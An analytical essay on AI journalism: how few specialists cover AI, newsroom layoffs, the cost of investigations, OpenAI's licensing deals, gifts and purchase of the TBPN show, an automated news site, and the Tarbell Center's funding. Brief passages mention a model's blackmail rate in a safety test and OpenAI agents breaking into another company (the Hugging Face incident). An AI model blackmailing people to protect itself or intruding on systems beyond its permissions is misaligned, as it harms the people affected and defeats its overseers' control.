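Hashim estimated that about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time and roughly 100 covered it part-time. A colleague at Tarbell reported these figures in early 2025 without explaining how Hashim had reached them. Tarbell's fundraising page gives a higher number, "just a few dozen" full-time reporters. Tarbell cites the shortage as a reason to donate, so it has an incentive to prefer a low count.

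Twenty looks too low for the whole world. Hashim himself could name three American newspapers with people dedicated to AI, and a world total also has to include reporters who write in Chinese, Japanese or German. The figure may be more accurate for specialists at large English-language outlets.

No rigorous independent count exists to compare it with. Companies that sell journalists' contact details publish totals, but these vary widely. The directory *Journalists covering artificial intelligence* lists 90, and its first few entries include three for MedPage Today and one for the senior gaming editor of Ars Technica. *Reach top Journalists who cover AI* lists 234. Notified, which sells publicity services, advertises more than 900 journalists covering "AI and tech", which could include phone reviewers. These companies benefit from a high count, as Tarbell does from a low one.

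Specialists probably write only a small part of AI news, whichever count is right. Even if there were 36 of them and each published an AI article every working day, they would produce about 760 articles a month. Allaham and colleagues' 27-country sample contained about 1,260 a month, and that was only about a quarter of the articles they had selected. Some of those must have been copies of the same agency story, but most AI articles still seem to come from people who usually cover something else.

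The number of specialists may have grown since early 2025. The New York Times and TIME have added reporters. The Washington Post has hired Miriam Waldvogel, a 2026 mathematics graduate, to cover technology and AI, according to Talking Biz News' *A tech columnist departure noted by AI*. But hiring announcements don't show how many reporters left, and earlier the same year the Post had laid off people who covered AI.

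### Lost readers and lost jobs

News sites are getting fewer visitors from Google. According to a January 2026 Reuters Institute report quoted by Truthout, traffic from ordinary Google searches fell by 33 percent worldwide and 38 percent in the United States between November 2024 and November 2025. The report used data on more than 2,500 sites from the analytics company Chartbeat. The 280 news executives the institute surveyed expected a further fall of 43 percent. These figures cover only search traffic, so a site that got a third of its visits from Google would have lost about 11 percent of its total.

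The Reuters Institute says it isn't clear how much of the fall is due to the AI summaries Google now puts above its search results. The Truthout article blames them for much of it, and its author runs a nonprofit that is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles. He cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked through to another website in 15 percent of searches without a summary and 8 percent of those with one. He concludes that summaries stopped almost half of the people who would normally have clicked. That goes beyond the evidence, because Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, where people would be less likely to click anyway.

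Some newspapers were in trouble well before then. Daily visits to the Washington Post's website fell from 22.5 million in early 2021 to about 3 million by mid-2024, according to Semafor figures cited in Blasting News' *Washington Post* (2026). CNA's *Jeff Bezos's Washington Post guts staff, shrinks news coverage* (2026) reports that the paper's average daily print circulation fell from 250,000 in 2020 to 97,000 in 2025.

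Publishers have responded by cutting staff. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) counts about 6,000 journalism job cuts in Britain and the United States in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025. Although the yearly number fell, each round of cuts left fewer people to do the work. In 2026 the Associated Press reduced its editorial staff by 60, BuzzFeed cut a third of its employees, and the BBC announced plans to cut about 2,000 jobs, or one in ten. Some publishers are also hiring. People Inc announced 195 cuts, mostly in print and older websites, in a year when it had added 320 employees.

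These totals don't show how many of the people who lost their jobs covered technology, but reports from individual outlets do. On February 4, 2026, The Washington Post began layoffs that its spokesperson said would affect a third of all employees. CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) puts the loss at nearly half the newsroom. The team covering technology, science, health and business shrank from 80 people to 33, according to a figure from Post reporter Drew Harwell in *The Washington Post is retreating from Silicon Valley when it matters most*. The technology desk lost 14 people. CJR reported that nine of the 14 health reporters also lost their jobs, as did about 14 people on the climate team, which was left with five or six.

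The loss of health and science reporters also affects AI coverage. A reporter who has covered medicine for years is well placed to judge a claim that a program diagnoses disease as well as doctors do.

Technology sites have also cut back. TechCrunch stopped covering Europe in June 2025, three months after a private equity firm bought it, and about ten people lost their jobs. Waugh (2025), in *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage*, reports that its monthly visitors fell from 12.12 million in September 2024 to 9.4 million in April 2025. The site is free and relies on advertising, sponsorship and events. It laid off more staff in December 2026, including a senior producer of its main podcast, according to Roush (2026), in *Producer Loconsolo among TechCrunch layoffs*. Business Insider cut at least five technology reporters in 2025. It laid off ten more newsroom staff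 in May 2026, its fourth round of layoffs in four years, according to TheWrap's *Business Insider Hit With Layoffs for 4th Year in a Row* (2026). The article also reports that it scaled back legal coverage while investing in workplace and markets reporting.

### What a reporter can do in a day

A reporter can turn a company announcement into an article in a few hours because the company supplies the numbers, quotations and pictures. To check the announcement, the reporter has to find each claim in the technical document, read the test conditions, look for results missing from the summary, and then find an outside expert, who also needs time to read the document. A reporter who stopped checking the Claude Opus 4 system card early would have the blackmail rate but not the passages that put it in context.

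Reporters who know the field can check claims faster. Someone who already knew that ARC Prize ran the test could check GPT-6 Astra's advertised score in minutes, but a general reporter might not have known there was anything to look up.

Sources take much longer to build. Hashim mentioned a reporter who moved from covering cryptocurrency to AI and, with Tarbell's support, spent a period just learning the subject and meeting people. Layoffs waste such work because people who trust a particular reporter may not talk to her replacement. The Post laid off Nitasha Tiku, who had covered Silicon Valley's culture for the paper since 2019. For one article on turmoil inside Google, she interviewed dozens of current and former employees (Roush, 2026, *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs*). TechCrunch's cuts in Europe included Mike Butcher, who had worked for the site for 18 years.

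AI reporters have given surprisingly little direct testimony about time pressure. Hashim described his impression from talking to them, and Tarbell writes on its fundraising page that reporters "frequently tell us" they lack time or resources and that in-depth investigations suffer most. Both accounts come from the same organisation, which has a stake in the matter. They are plausible, and consistent with Marisa Porto's complaint that reporters move on before anyone can tell whether a product worked. But reporters already relied on announcements before the latest layoffs, as Brennen, Howard and Nielsen showed in their 2018 study of British coverage.

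Lack of time is also a poor excuse for some errors. Live Science got the size of Astra's price rise wrong. Checking the figure with a calculator would have caught the mistake, and a reporter with much more time might still have made it.

### What an investigation would have to earn

A publisher might prefer announcements because longer reporting projects cost more, as a rough calculation shows. Tarbell pays early-career reporters up to $50,000 for a programme that includes a nine-month placement. Over the placement's roughly 195 working days, the maximum comes to about $256 a day. Tarbell's grants for individual reporting projects run from $1,000 to $15,000, and at that daily rate the largest would pay for about 12 weeks of work.

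The other figures are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- An article based on an announcement takes half a day, and one that checks the announcement takes four days.
- An investigation costs $15,000 in total.
- Each page view brings in 1 cent from advertising.
- Each new subscription brings in $100.

The number of page views needed to repay an article is then

page views = cost ÷ revenue per page view

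and the same division gives the number of subscriptions. Each of the last two columns below assumes that the article has no other income.

| Article | Cost | Page views needed | New subscriptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | $128 | 12,800 | 1.3 |
| Checked announcement | $1,026 | 102,600 | 10 |
| Investigation | $15,000 | 1,500,000 | 150 |

One and a half million page views would be a lot for a technology site. If each reader viewed the investigation once, about 16 percent of TechCrunch's visitors in April 2025 would have had to read it. Advertising might bring in 2 cents a view instead of one, which would halve every number in that column. But the investigation would still need more than 100 times as many page views as the announcement, because that ratio depends only on what the two stories cost to produce.

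Subscriptions look more promising, but that depends on how many readers subscribe. If one reader in 1,000 does, the investigation needs 150,000 readers, a tenth of what it needs from advertising. If only one in 10,000 does, it needs 1.5 million, the same as from advertising. A publisher also can't easily tell which article persuaded someone to subscribe, so an editor may undervalue an investigation that readers remembered months later.

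The real cost is probably higher than $15,000, since an experienced reporter earns more than a trainee and the publisher has to pay for editing, legal advice and perhaps travel. Competitors can then summarise the findings in an hour and take some of the readers.

Much of an investigation's value goes to people other than the publisher. After Vox revealed OpenAI's restrictive non-disclosure agreements, the company promptly changed them, which helped even those employees who had never visited Vox's website. An investigation can therefore benefit society by more than it costs and still lose the publisher money, which is the best argument for funding some of this reporting in other ways.

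### Money, training or interest

Hashim told Filan that the main problem is funding. He believes many people want to do good work on AI and can, but that nobody has the money to pay them. He thinks education matters too, but less. But the main problem could instead be that reporters don't know enough about AI, or that editors could afford more coverage and don't want it.

During the Post's layoffs, its executive editor, Matt Murray, said technology would be one of the paper's priorities. But the paper laid off its Amazon reporter, as Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Laid Off One Third of Its Staff* (2026) pointed out. At first sight this supports Hashim, since Murray apparently wanted technology coverage but lacked the money for it.

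Lack of money does not fully explain the size of the cuts. The team that included technology lost 59 percent of its people, more than the newsroom as a whole, and an editor short of money would normally protect his priorities. Murray said politics would remain the largest desk and stay central to the growth in subscribers. He may have been less interested in technology than he said, or he may have expected it to bring in less money. The Post's budget also depended on how much its owner, Jeff Bezos, was willing to lose. He is one of the richest people in the world, so the lack of money was partly his decision.

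Editors can also expand AI coverage without a larger budget. NPR did so after Coxon left Anthropic, presumably by having its staff do less of something else. This is evidence that a lack of interest limits coverage, although reassigning staff for a week doesn't fund a 12-week investigation.

The case for training is stronger than Hashim allows if most AI articles come from general reporters. Hiring ten more specialists would do little for those articles, whereas teaching a few hundred general reporters to ask how a company ran a test might improve many of them. But training also needs funding, because reporters find it hard to take time off to learn. At Tarbell's rate, a month of study costs about $5,600, not including the teacher's pay. A newsroom can sometimes hire someone who already has some of the knowledge, as the Post did when it chose a mathematics graduate, but that person may still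 lack sources inside AI companies.

An experiment could separate the effects of training and time. Researchers could give the same system card to reporters with and without training in AI, with half of each group getting two hours to write about it and the other half four days. Specialists would then check the articles for errors and missing conditions without knowing who wrote them. If time is the main problem, the extra days should greatly improve both groups' articles. If training is the main problem, untrained reporters given four days should still miss many of the same things as those given two hours.

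To test editors' interest in AI, a donor would have to offer newsrooms a reporter's salary for any subject and see how many chose AI. If most did, a lack of money had been holding them back, but if they hired political or sports reporters, AI wasn't high on their list. Existing programmes don't test this. MIT Technology Review, The Information and TIME all hosted Tarbell fellows in 2024, which shows that editors will accept an AI reporter when someone else helps to pay, but they might have accepted a subsidised sports reporter just as readily.

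## Dependence on the companies being covered

AI companies give journalists announcements, interviews and data for free, so an editor who can't pay for an investigation can still get plenty of material on AI. Some of these companies also pay publishers to use their articles, and OpenAI gives money to newsrooms and has bought a talk show. A news organisation can therefore rely on an AI company for information, have a financial interest in it, or be owned by it. Any of these could bias coverage, though not always in the company's favour.

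### Needing a company's information

AI companies decide who gets early briefings and access to unreleased models, so a reporter who writes a harsh article may fear being left out next time. That fear would make coverage gentler even without a threat. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate, because an article doesn't reveal which questions the reporter decided not to ask. Studies that count how often reporters quote industry sources show dependence on those sources, but not whether reporters are afraid of losing access.

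Companies control which of their data reporters see. Platformer published exclusive data from Anthropic on how people use Claude, and reported that AI was both automating and augmenting human work. Only Anthropic could have supplied those figures, and reporters can't search the underlying records for less flattering patterns.

People who have worked inside a company are often the best check on its official information. Employers commonly make staff keep trade secrets, but the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI's agreements went much further.

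### The Vox investigation

That month Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, left the company. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and other former employees kept quiet. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, explained why. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It barred them for life from criticising the company, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had confirmed publicly that he gave up what was likely a huge sum to leave without signing.

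The article appeared on May 17. OpenAI hadn't replied before publication, but a spokesperson told Piper afterwards that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so over an unsigned agreement. Her sources said this was a change of policy. The next day Altman conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, apologised, and wrote that he hadn't known about it.

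For her second article, which Vox published on May 22, Piper checked that claim against hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A separation letter told employees to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI's representatives resisted requests for more time. When one man sought legal advice rather than signing, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him he wouldn't be able to sell them. OpenAI was a private company, so employees could usually sell only when it arranged a sale. Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law, one of whom called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

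OpenAI had cited the incorporation documents of the company that held employees' shares as its authority for all this. Piper read them and found that they did give OpenAI wide power to take back equity or block its sale. All three signatures approving them were Altman's, from April 2023. She asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, and it didn't directly answer. Vox published the key documents with the article.

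Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested that Altman had known. The signatures don't prove that he did, because chief executives sign long documents without reading every clause, but they do mean his denial needed more explanation than he gave.

On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says this freed most of them. Piper pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't promised to let critics take part in share sales.

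The policy had been in place since 2019, and OpenAI freed most former employees within a week of Piper's first article. The company might have changed the policy eventually. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a leaked message that staff had noticed the provision about a month earlier. Staff had also begun asking questions, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives had to answer them at a meeting on May 22.

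For this story, Piper needed former employees who trusted her, lawyers who could tell her what was normal, and time to read, but not a company briefing or an unreleased model. Official access also helped, though less. She had interviewed Brockman and Sutskever in 2019, so she could contrast their stated wish for outside input with a contract that kept former employees from giving any.

### What leaks and former employees make possible

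In June 2024 a group of other insiders, including Kokotajlo, told The New York Times that OpenAI was racing recklessly towards AGI, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. Vox's reporting doesn't fully explain why they spoke out, since Kokotajlo had never signed the agreement. By October 2026 a former OpenAI safety official had called the technology an "alien mind" in a conversation with Ezra Klein, according to Leeman's *Ex-AI Employee David Robinson Says They Built 'Alien Mind'* (2026).

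Insiders can also reveal whether a company kept its promises. OpenAI had said it would devote a fifth of its computing power over four years to Sutskever and Leike's team. Fortune (May 2024) listed among the company's troubles the news that the team hadn't received the promised computing power. A reporter who relied on the original announcement could not have known this.

Relying on former employees can bias coverage against a company. People who resign in protest have more reason to call a reporter than people who are content, and some now work for competitors. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Sam Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew about the company's practices. Markov was by then a researcher at Anthropic. Reporters who quote him need to mention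 his employer, although working there doesn't make his accusation false.

Leaked documents are safer evidence because a reporter can check a signature regardless of the leaker's motive, but the leaker still decides which pages to hand over. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left in 2024, for example, never worked on the models of 2026.

### Licences and lawsuits

A week after Piper's second article, her employer, Vox Media, announced a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), dated May 29, says that articles from Vox, The Verge, New York magazine and other titles would help inform ChatGPT's answers. The Atlantic announced a similar deal the same day. Such licences typically let an AI company train models on a publisher's articles and use the articles in a chatbot's replies, with links to the originals. Axios'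 *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) noted that neither publisher disclosed its terms. The largest known deal is with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, and The Verge cites an estimate of $250 million over five years for it.

A publisher that licenses its work to an AI company benefits if the company prospers and renews the deal, so it has a reason to go easy on the company, while a publisher that is suing has the opposite interest. The New York Times accuses OpenAI of copyright infringement, and its case benefits if people believe OpenAI took work it should have paid for. But the Times would struggle to claim large damages over a product nobody wanted, so articles about a powerful technology built on other people's work serve its financial interest better than articles dismissing AI as useless.

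One company can have both interests. The Times has a licensing deal as well as a lawsuit, according to CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). In a discussion of how such deals affect that lawsuit, Willison quotes The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, as saying that licences help the industry. If publishers can sell these rights for real money, an AI company will find it harder to argue in court that it owes nothing for them.

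There is little sign that a licensing deal with OpenAI or a lawsuit against it stops newsrooms from publishing. Vox ran both of Piper's articles in the fortnight before Vox Media announced its licence, when the two companies were presumably still negotiating. This is weak evidence if the journalists didn't know about the talks, and the New York Magazine Union said its members first heard of the deal when management announced it. The Atlantic provides stronger evidence, because its senior editor for technology called the magazine's own deal "a devil's bargain" after it was announced, as Nieman Lab reports. At the Times, Klein and Roose urged readers to take AGI seriously despite the lawsuit, though OpenAI has little reason to fear that message.

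These cases are evidence against outright suppression, but they don't rule out smaller effects, such as an editor giving a reporter two days instead of four for a story about a partner. Nieman Lab (2025) counted 19 publishers and organisations with ties to OpenAI by January 2025. A researcher could check whether the publishers' coverage changed after they signed, using similar outlets that never signed as a comparison.

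Individual writers may have no say in whether their work is licensed. Max Read wrote an article for New York magazine about "AI slop", low-quality material made with AI, and asked the magazine's publisher, Vox Media, to leave it out of its licence to OpenAI. He told CJR that Vox Media's lawyers refused and wouldn't tell him what OpenAI would use the article for. He signed because he needed the money. He roughly estimated that the article was worth $5 to $50 to OpenAI. The licence gave Read a grievance against the AI industry and no reason to please it. The same deal could therefore give a publisher a reason to favour AI companies and make its writers more critical of them.

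### OpenAI's gifts to newsrooms

OpenAI also gives money and free software to journalism organisations. Richard Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, put the total at $25 million in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (October 2026). Three gifts make up most of that. Two went to the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit that funds local newsrooms, as Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports. The third went to the Lenfest Institute, which also supports local journalism and received an equal amount from Microsoft, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024).

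| OpenAI's gift | Cash | Credits for AI products |
|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Lenfest Institute, 2024 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| American Journalism Project, 2026 | $5 million | $3 million |
| Total | $12.5 million | $10.5 million |

Nearly half of the $23 million is in credits, which probably cost OpenAI less than their face value and which get newsrooms used to its products. OpenAI (2026) lists further support, including more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for graduate students and staff at two journalism schools. Tom Rubin, who oversees the company's dealings with publishers, told Axios that it backs the American Journalism Project's newsrooms because "they demonstrate that the technology can benefit society."

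These programmes mostly pay for newsrooms to use AI, for example by funding engineers to make archives searchable. A newsroom could take the money, criticise OpenAI freely and still end up with more people working on AI tools than reporting on AI.

OpenAI's deal with Axios also pays for reporting. OpenAI is covering the start-up costs of 13 local newsletters over three years, and in return it can train its models on the articles Axios makes free to read. The two companies won't disclose how much OpenAI is paying, or whether Axios has given up the right to sue. Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, told CJR that the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. Axios has continued to report on damaging allegations, including claims that ChatGPT played a role in teenagers' suicides, and its local reporters have covered fights over data centres.

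VandeHei thinks readers should decide whether the coverage is biased. But most Axios articles about OpenAI don't mention the deal, and many readers therefore don't know about it. If the coverage does seem too friendly, the money might not be the cause, because VandeHei already wanted to automate much of local news when he began approaching AI companies in late 2023.

### TBPN

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show that streams for three hours every weekday. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) cites a reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. The show had 11 staff and earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, came from start-ups, and Altman had invested in Coogan's first company, according to KIOS's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'*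 (2026).

OpenAI promised that TBPN would keep its editorial independence and choose its own guests. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's communications and political work, told Semafor that the purchase agreement includes this commitment. TBPN now reports to Lehane, and its team also helps with OpenAI's marketing.

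The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argues that these arrangements contradict each other, since OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace anyone. OpenAI replies that big companies have long owned news organisations, and its newsletter gives MSNBC and Bloomberg News as examples, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*. Unlike TBPN, those newsrooms did not answer to their owners' communications chiefs, which weakens the comparison.

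Lehane's better argument is that the show will be more effective the more people regard it as independent. That gives OpenAI a reason to keep its promise, at least while it gains more from the show being trusted than from controlling it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, tried running a publication, Future.com, which a Bloomberg journalist called "a snooze fest", according to The Nation (2026). The firm went back to posting on its own site.

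OpenAI also shut down TBPN's advertising business, which the show had expected to bring in $30 million in 2026. TBPN was already taking money from an AI company, since Google's Gemini division had been one of its sponsors (The Next Web, 2026). But the show could have survived losing one of its several sponsors much more easily than it could now survive a quarrel with OpenAI.

Any change in the show's tone will be hard to detect because it was so friendly to begin with. KIOS describes the hosts banging a giant gong to celebrate funding rounds. Their treatment of OpenAI's competitors would be more informative, especially if those companies' executives stopped appearing or began to face harder questions than Altman. The show was still running in November 2026, when Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026) advised publicists on how to pitch it.

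### The Wire by Acutus

TBPN's ownership is public, but The Wire by Acutus, a news site that appeared in December 2025, named no owner, editors or reporters. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, an April 2026 investigation for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston alleged that the site was largely automated and that a political committee linked to OpenAI appeared to be paying for it. The Verge relayed his findings, according to AIChief's *Is OpenAI's PAC funding an AI-staffed 'news' site?*.

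The evidence of automation is strong. Johnston looked into the site after a "Michael Chen" emailed the advocacy group Encode for an interview and no reporter by that name could be found. An AI detector classed 69 percent of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-written and another 28 percent as partly machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's public code also included a button for generating a draft and settings for an "AI interviewer". According to the site's records, its reviewing software had marked 42 articles as needing revision, but someone published them anyway.

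The link to OpenAI is much less certain, because it depends on a chain of connections:

1. Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, promoted Acutus articles online, and many articles favoured the interests of Novus' clients.
2. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, among those clients.
3. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC, meaning a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections.
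4. Leading the Future gets most of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from Andreessen Horowitz.

Johnston found no payment from the committee to Acutus. Novus could have worked for Targeted Victory on something else, and only about 15 percent of the articles were about AI. Others promoted drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican candidates, as a public relations firm with many clients might want. The AI articles fit his theory, since they attacked Anthropic and state AI laws, and Leading the Future opposes state regulation, according to Tom's Hardware. Futurism reasonably called the connection "not a smoking gun". Johnston isn't neutral, since he says an anonymous account tied to the same political network had targeted him.

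In a statement to WIRED quoted by Obsolete, OpenAI denied any corporate affiliation with Leading the Future and said it had given the committee no funding or other support. That could be true even if Johnston is right about Acutus, because Brockman can donate his own money. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Leading the Future had both distanced themselves from the site, which had published nothing since the story broke.

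Acutus seems to have had few readers, and Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. But a Harvard professor did answer its questions, apparently without realising that software had sent them.

### The companies' complaint

Technology companies have their own explanation for wanting friendlier outlets. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, says Silicon Valley blames traditional media for at least part of the public's distrust of AI. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the TBPN purchase, said she wanted a "constructive conversation" about the changes AI brings. OpenAI has also complained about an NBC article, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, which is mainly about grants from donors worried about AI risk.

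The available counts offer little support for the companies' claim that coverage is unfair. Most of the 2022–2024 articles in Allaham and colleagues' 27-country sample described no negative impact. Coverage may well have become more negative in 2026, but that year OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and accurate reports of a break-in are bound to be negative. To show unfairness, the companies would have to compare the articles with what happened. They can do that in particular cases, such as Live Science's inflated figure for Astra's price rise, where they could ask for a correction.

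## The Tarbell Center and other efforts to improve AI journalism

Several nonprofits offer reporters money, training or advice, giving newsrooms an alternative to AI companies when they need help paying for AI coverage. One of these nonprofits, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, works only on AI and has grown quickly since 2022. Its results are harder to judge than its growth, because most of the available figures count what Tarbell paid for and don't indicate how much of it would have happened anyway.

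Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for nonprofits. It is named after Ida Tarbell, an American journalist who investigated Standard Oil for McClure's Magazine between 1902 and 1904.

In September 2025 the Tarbell Center explained its reasoning on a fundraising page. It cited a shortage of money for investigations and said newsrooms focus on model releases and funding deals, which leaves little time for slower subjects such as technical research and Chinese policy. Many journalists also doubt that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years, and Tarbell thinks a key reason is that few have studied the evidence. This last point is the weakest, since a reporter could study the evidence closely and still have doubts.

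Tarbell trains reporters through its fellowship, pays for single projects through reporting grants, and offers residencies that give senior writers time to learn the subject. It also publishes Transformer, Hashim's newsletter for people who make decisions about AI. A fund it announced in October 2026 will pay newsrooms directly to build their own AI teams.

### The fellowship

The Tarbell Center takes six months to choose its fellows for 2027–28, according to its web page *Fellowship*. Applications opened on September 28, 2026. Candidates do a work test over the winter, then have one interview with Tarbell and another with newsrooms, so editors meet them before Tarbell announces its choices in late March. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship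 shaping coverage of their pet issue*, an article about the dispute over Tarbell's donors.

The fellows then take a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) advertised ten weeks of training, but the 2027 dates cover nine. After a week of in-person workshops and talks, each fellow works as a reporter in a newsroom from September to May. CBS News, TIME and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism have hosted fellows. If the placement suits both the newsroom and the fellow, it can last another year.

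Pay has risen quickly.

| Fellowship | Number of fellows | Pay | Pay for senior fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 16 | Up to $50,000 | – |
| 2026–27 | 20 planned | $60,000–80,000 | $90,000–110,000 |
| 2027–28 | Selection in March 2027 | $75,000–120,000 | $115,000–135,000 |

Few experienced reporters would leave a job for a temporary one at $50,000 in New York or San Francisco, so the higher pay should widen the choice of candidates, but each fellow also costs more. Tarbell Center's *Program Director, Fellowship*, a job advert, describes plans to grow from 15 fellows a year to more than 30 on a budget of at least $3.5 million, or roughly $117,000 for each of 30 fellows. It puts Tarbell's whole budget at $4 million in 2025 and $14 million by 2027. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a grants database, lists nearly $26 million in donations since 2022.

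The fellowship will do little to improve AI coverage in most of the world. In September 2026 its partner newsrooms were in the United States, London and Hong Kong, and Tarbell warns that it can rarely sponsor visas. A reporter in Lagos or São Paulo would do better to apply for a grant.

### Reporting grants and residencies

Tarbell gives individual journalists $1,000 to $20,000 for a reporting project. The maximum was $15,000 in 2025. A Tarbell call for proposals reproduced by CASW, an American organisation for science writers, covers six subjects: frontier AI companies, policy and politics, explainers, governments and armed forces, labour, and China.

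According to Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*, freelancers and staff reporters anywhere can apply without first having a publisher, though Tarbell prefers established and influential outlets. It aims to decide within four weeks of the deadline. Under the 2025 rules in GFMD's *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, applicants needed a letter of interest from an editor before they received any money, which reduces the risk of paying for an article that nobody will publish.

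Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, gives the criteria as likely impact, reach among influential readers, the applicant's experience, and the project's feasibility. A story for a few hundred legislators could therefore be funded ahead of one for a million general readers. That makes sense for an article about a bill, but less sense for an explainer, which is most useful to people who don't already follow the subject.

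By September 2025 Tarbell had funded more than 25 projects. In one, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico examined the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain. Around the time of the Paris AI summit, Le Monde published another, about how to evaluate the safety of AI models.

The residency program has been much smaller, with three writers by the same date. Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at Rest of World, covered Chinese AI. Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent at The New York Times, spent six months studying AI and exploring ideas for journalism projects, then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Hashim was the third. Tarbell wants eight residents a year by 2027, for six to twelve months each.

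### Transformer

Hashim's residency turned into a permanent job running Transformer, Tarbell's newsletter. Tarbell is therefore also a publisher, and it competes for attention with the outlets it supports. Transformer had a little over 6,000 subscribers in September 2025, and Tarbell hoped to reach 40,000 with a staff of five.

Tarbell says Transformer has improved the debate, and its evidence is that the Financial Times, Politico, Semafor and others have cited it. A citation shows that a journalist found something in the newsletter worth using, but not that it changed anyone's mind. A small audience isn't necessarily a failure if it includes the people drafting an AI bill, and Tarbell could help show that it does by publishing how many subscribers work in government. One admirer on the fundraising page called the newsletter critical infrastructure "for the community", which sounds like praise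 from someone who already followed AI safety.

### The $10 million fund

On October 4, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would begin making grants to whole newsrooms. It plans to give away at least $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier, it had planned a $500,000 pilot for 2026.

*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that the first two grants total $730,000. "Machine Gods", a video show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton in partnership with NPR, gets $480,000. NPR's Power and Influence team gets $250,000 to expand its coverage of AI, politics and money. The $250,000 would pay for two or three reporters for a year at the rates Tarbell pays ordinary fellows.

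The NPR grant will probably add more new journalism than the grant to Roose and Newton. Roose and Newton already had a large audience from their podcast Hard Fork and could probably have found sponsors or another network. Without Tarbell's money, their show might have been smaller or carried more advertising, but it would probably exist. NPR is less likely to have found $250,000 for its work by itself. Tarbell could argue that the show's reach justifies the grant, since it will appear twice a week, be free to watch, and attract people who would never open a policy newsletter. The show is still a surprising first choice for an organisation whose reporting grants mostly go to written journalism.

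Newsrooms can apply to the current round until December 11, 2026. The priorities overlap with those of the reporting grants but add incident reporting and what Roush lists as "AI's transformative potential". Incident reporting would cover events like the Hugging Face break-in. A dedicated team could have returned to that story once METR published its findings.

*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that grants will normally range from $50,000 to $500,000, though larger ones are possible. If none exceeds $500,000, Tarbell must make at least 19 more grants by the end of 2027 to meet its $10 million target.

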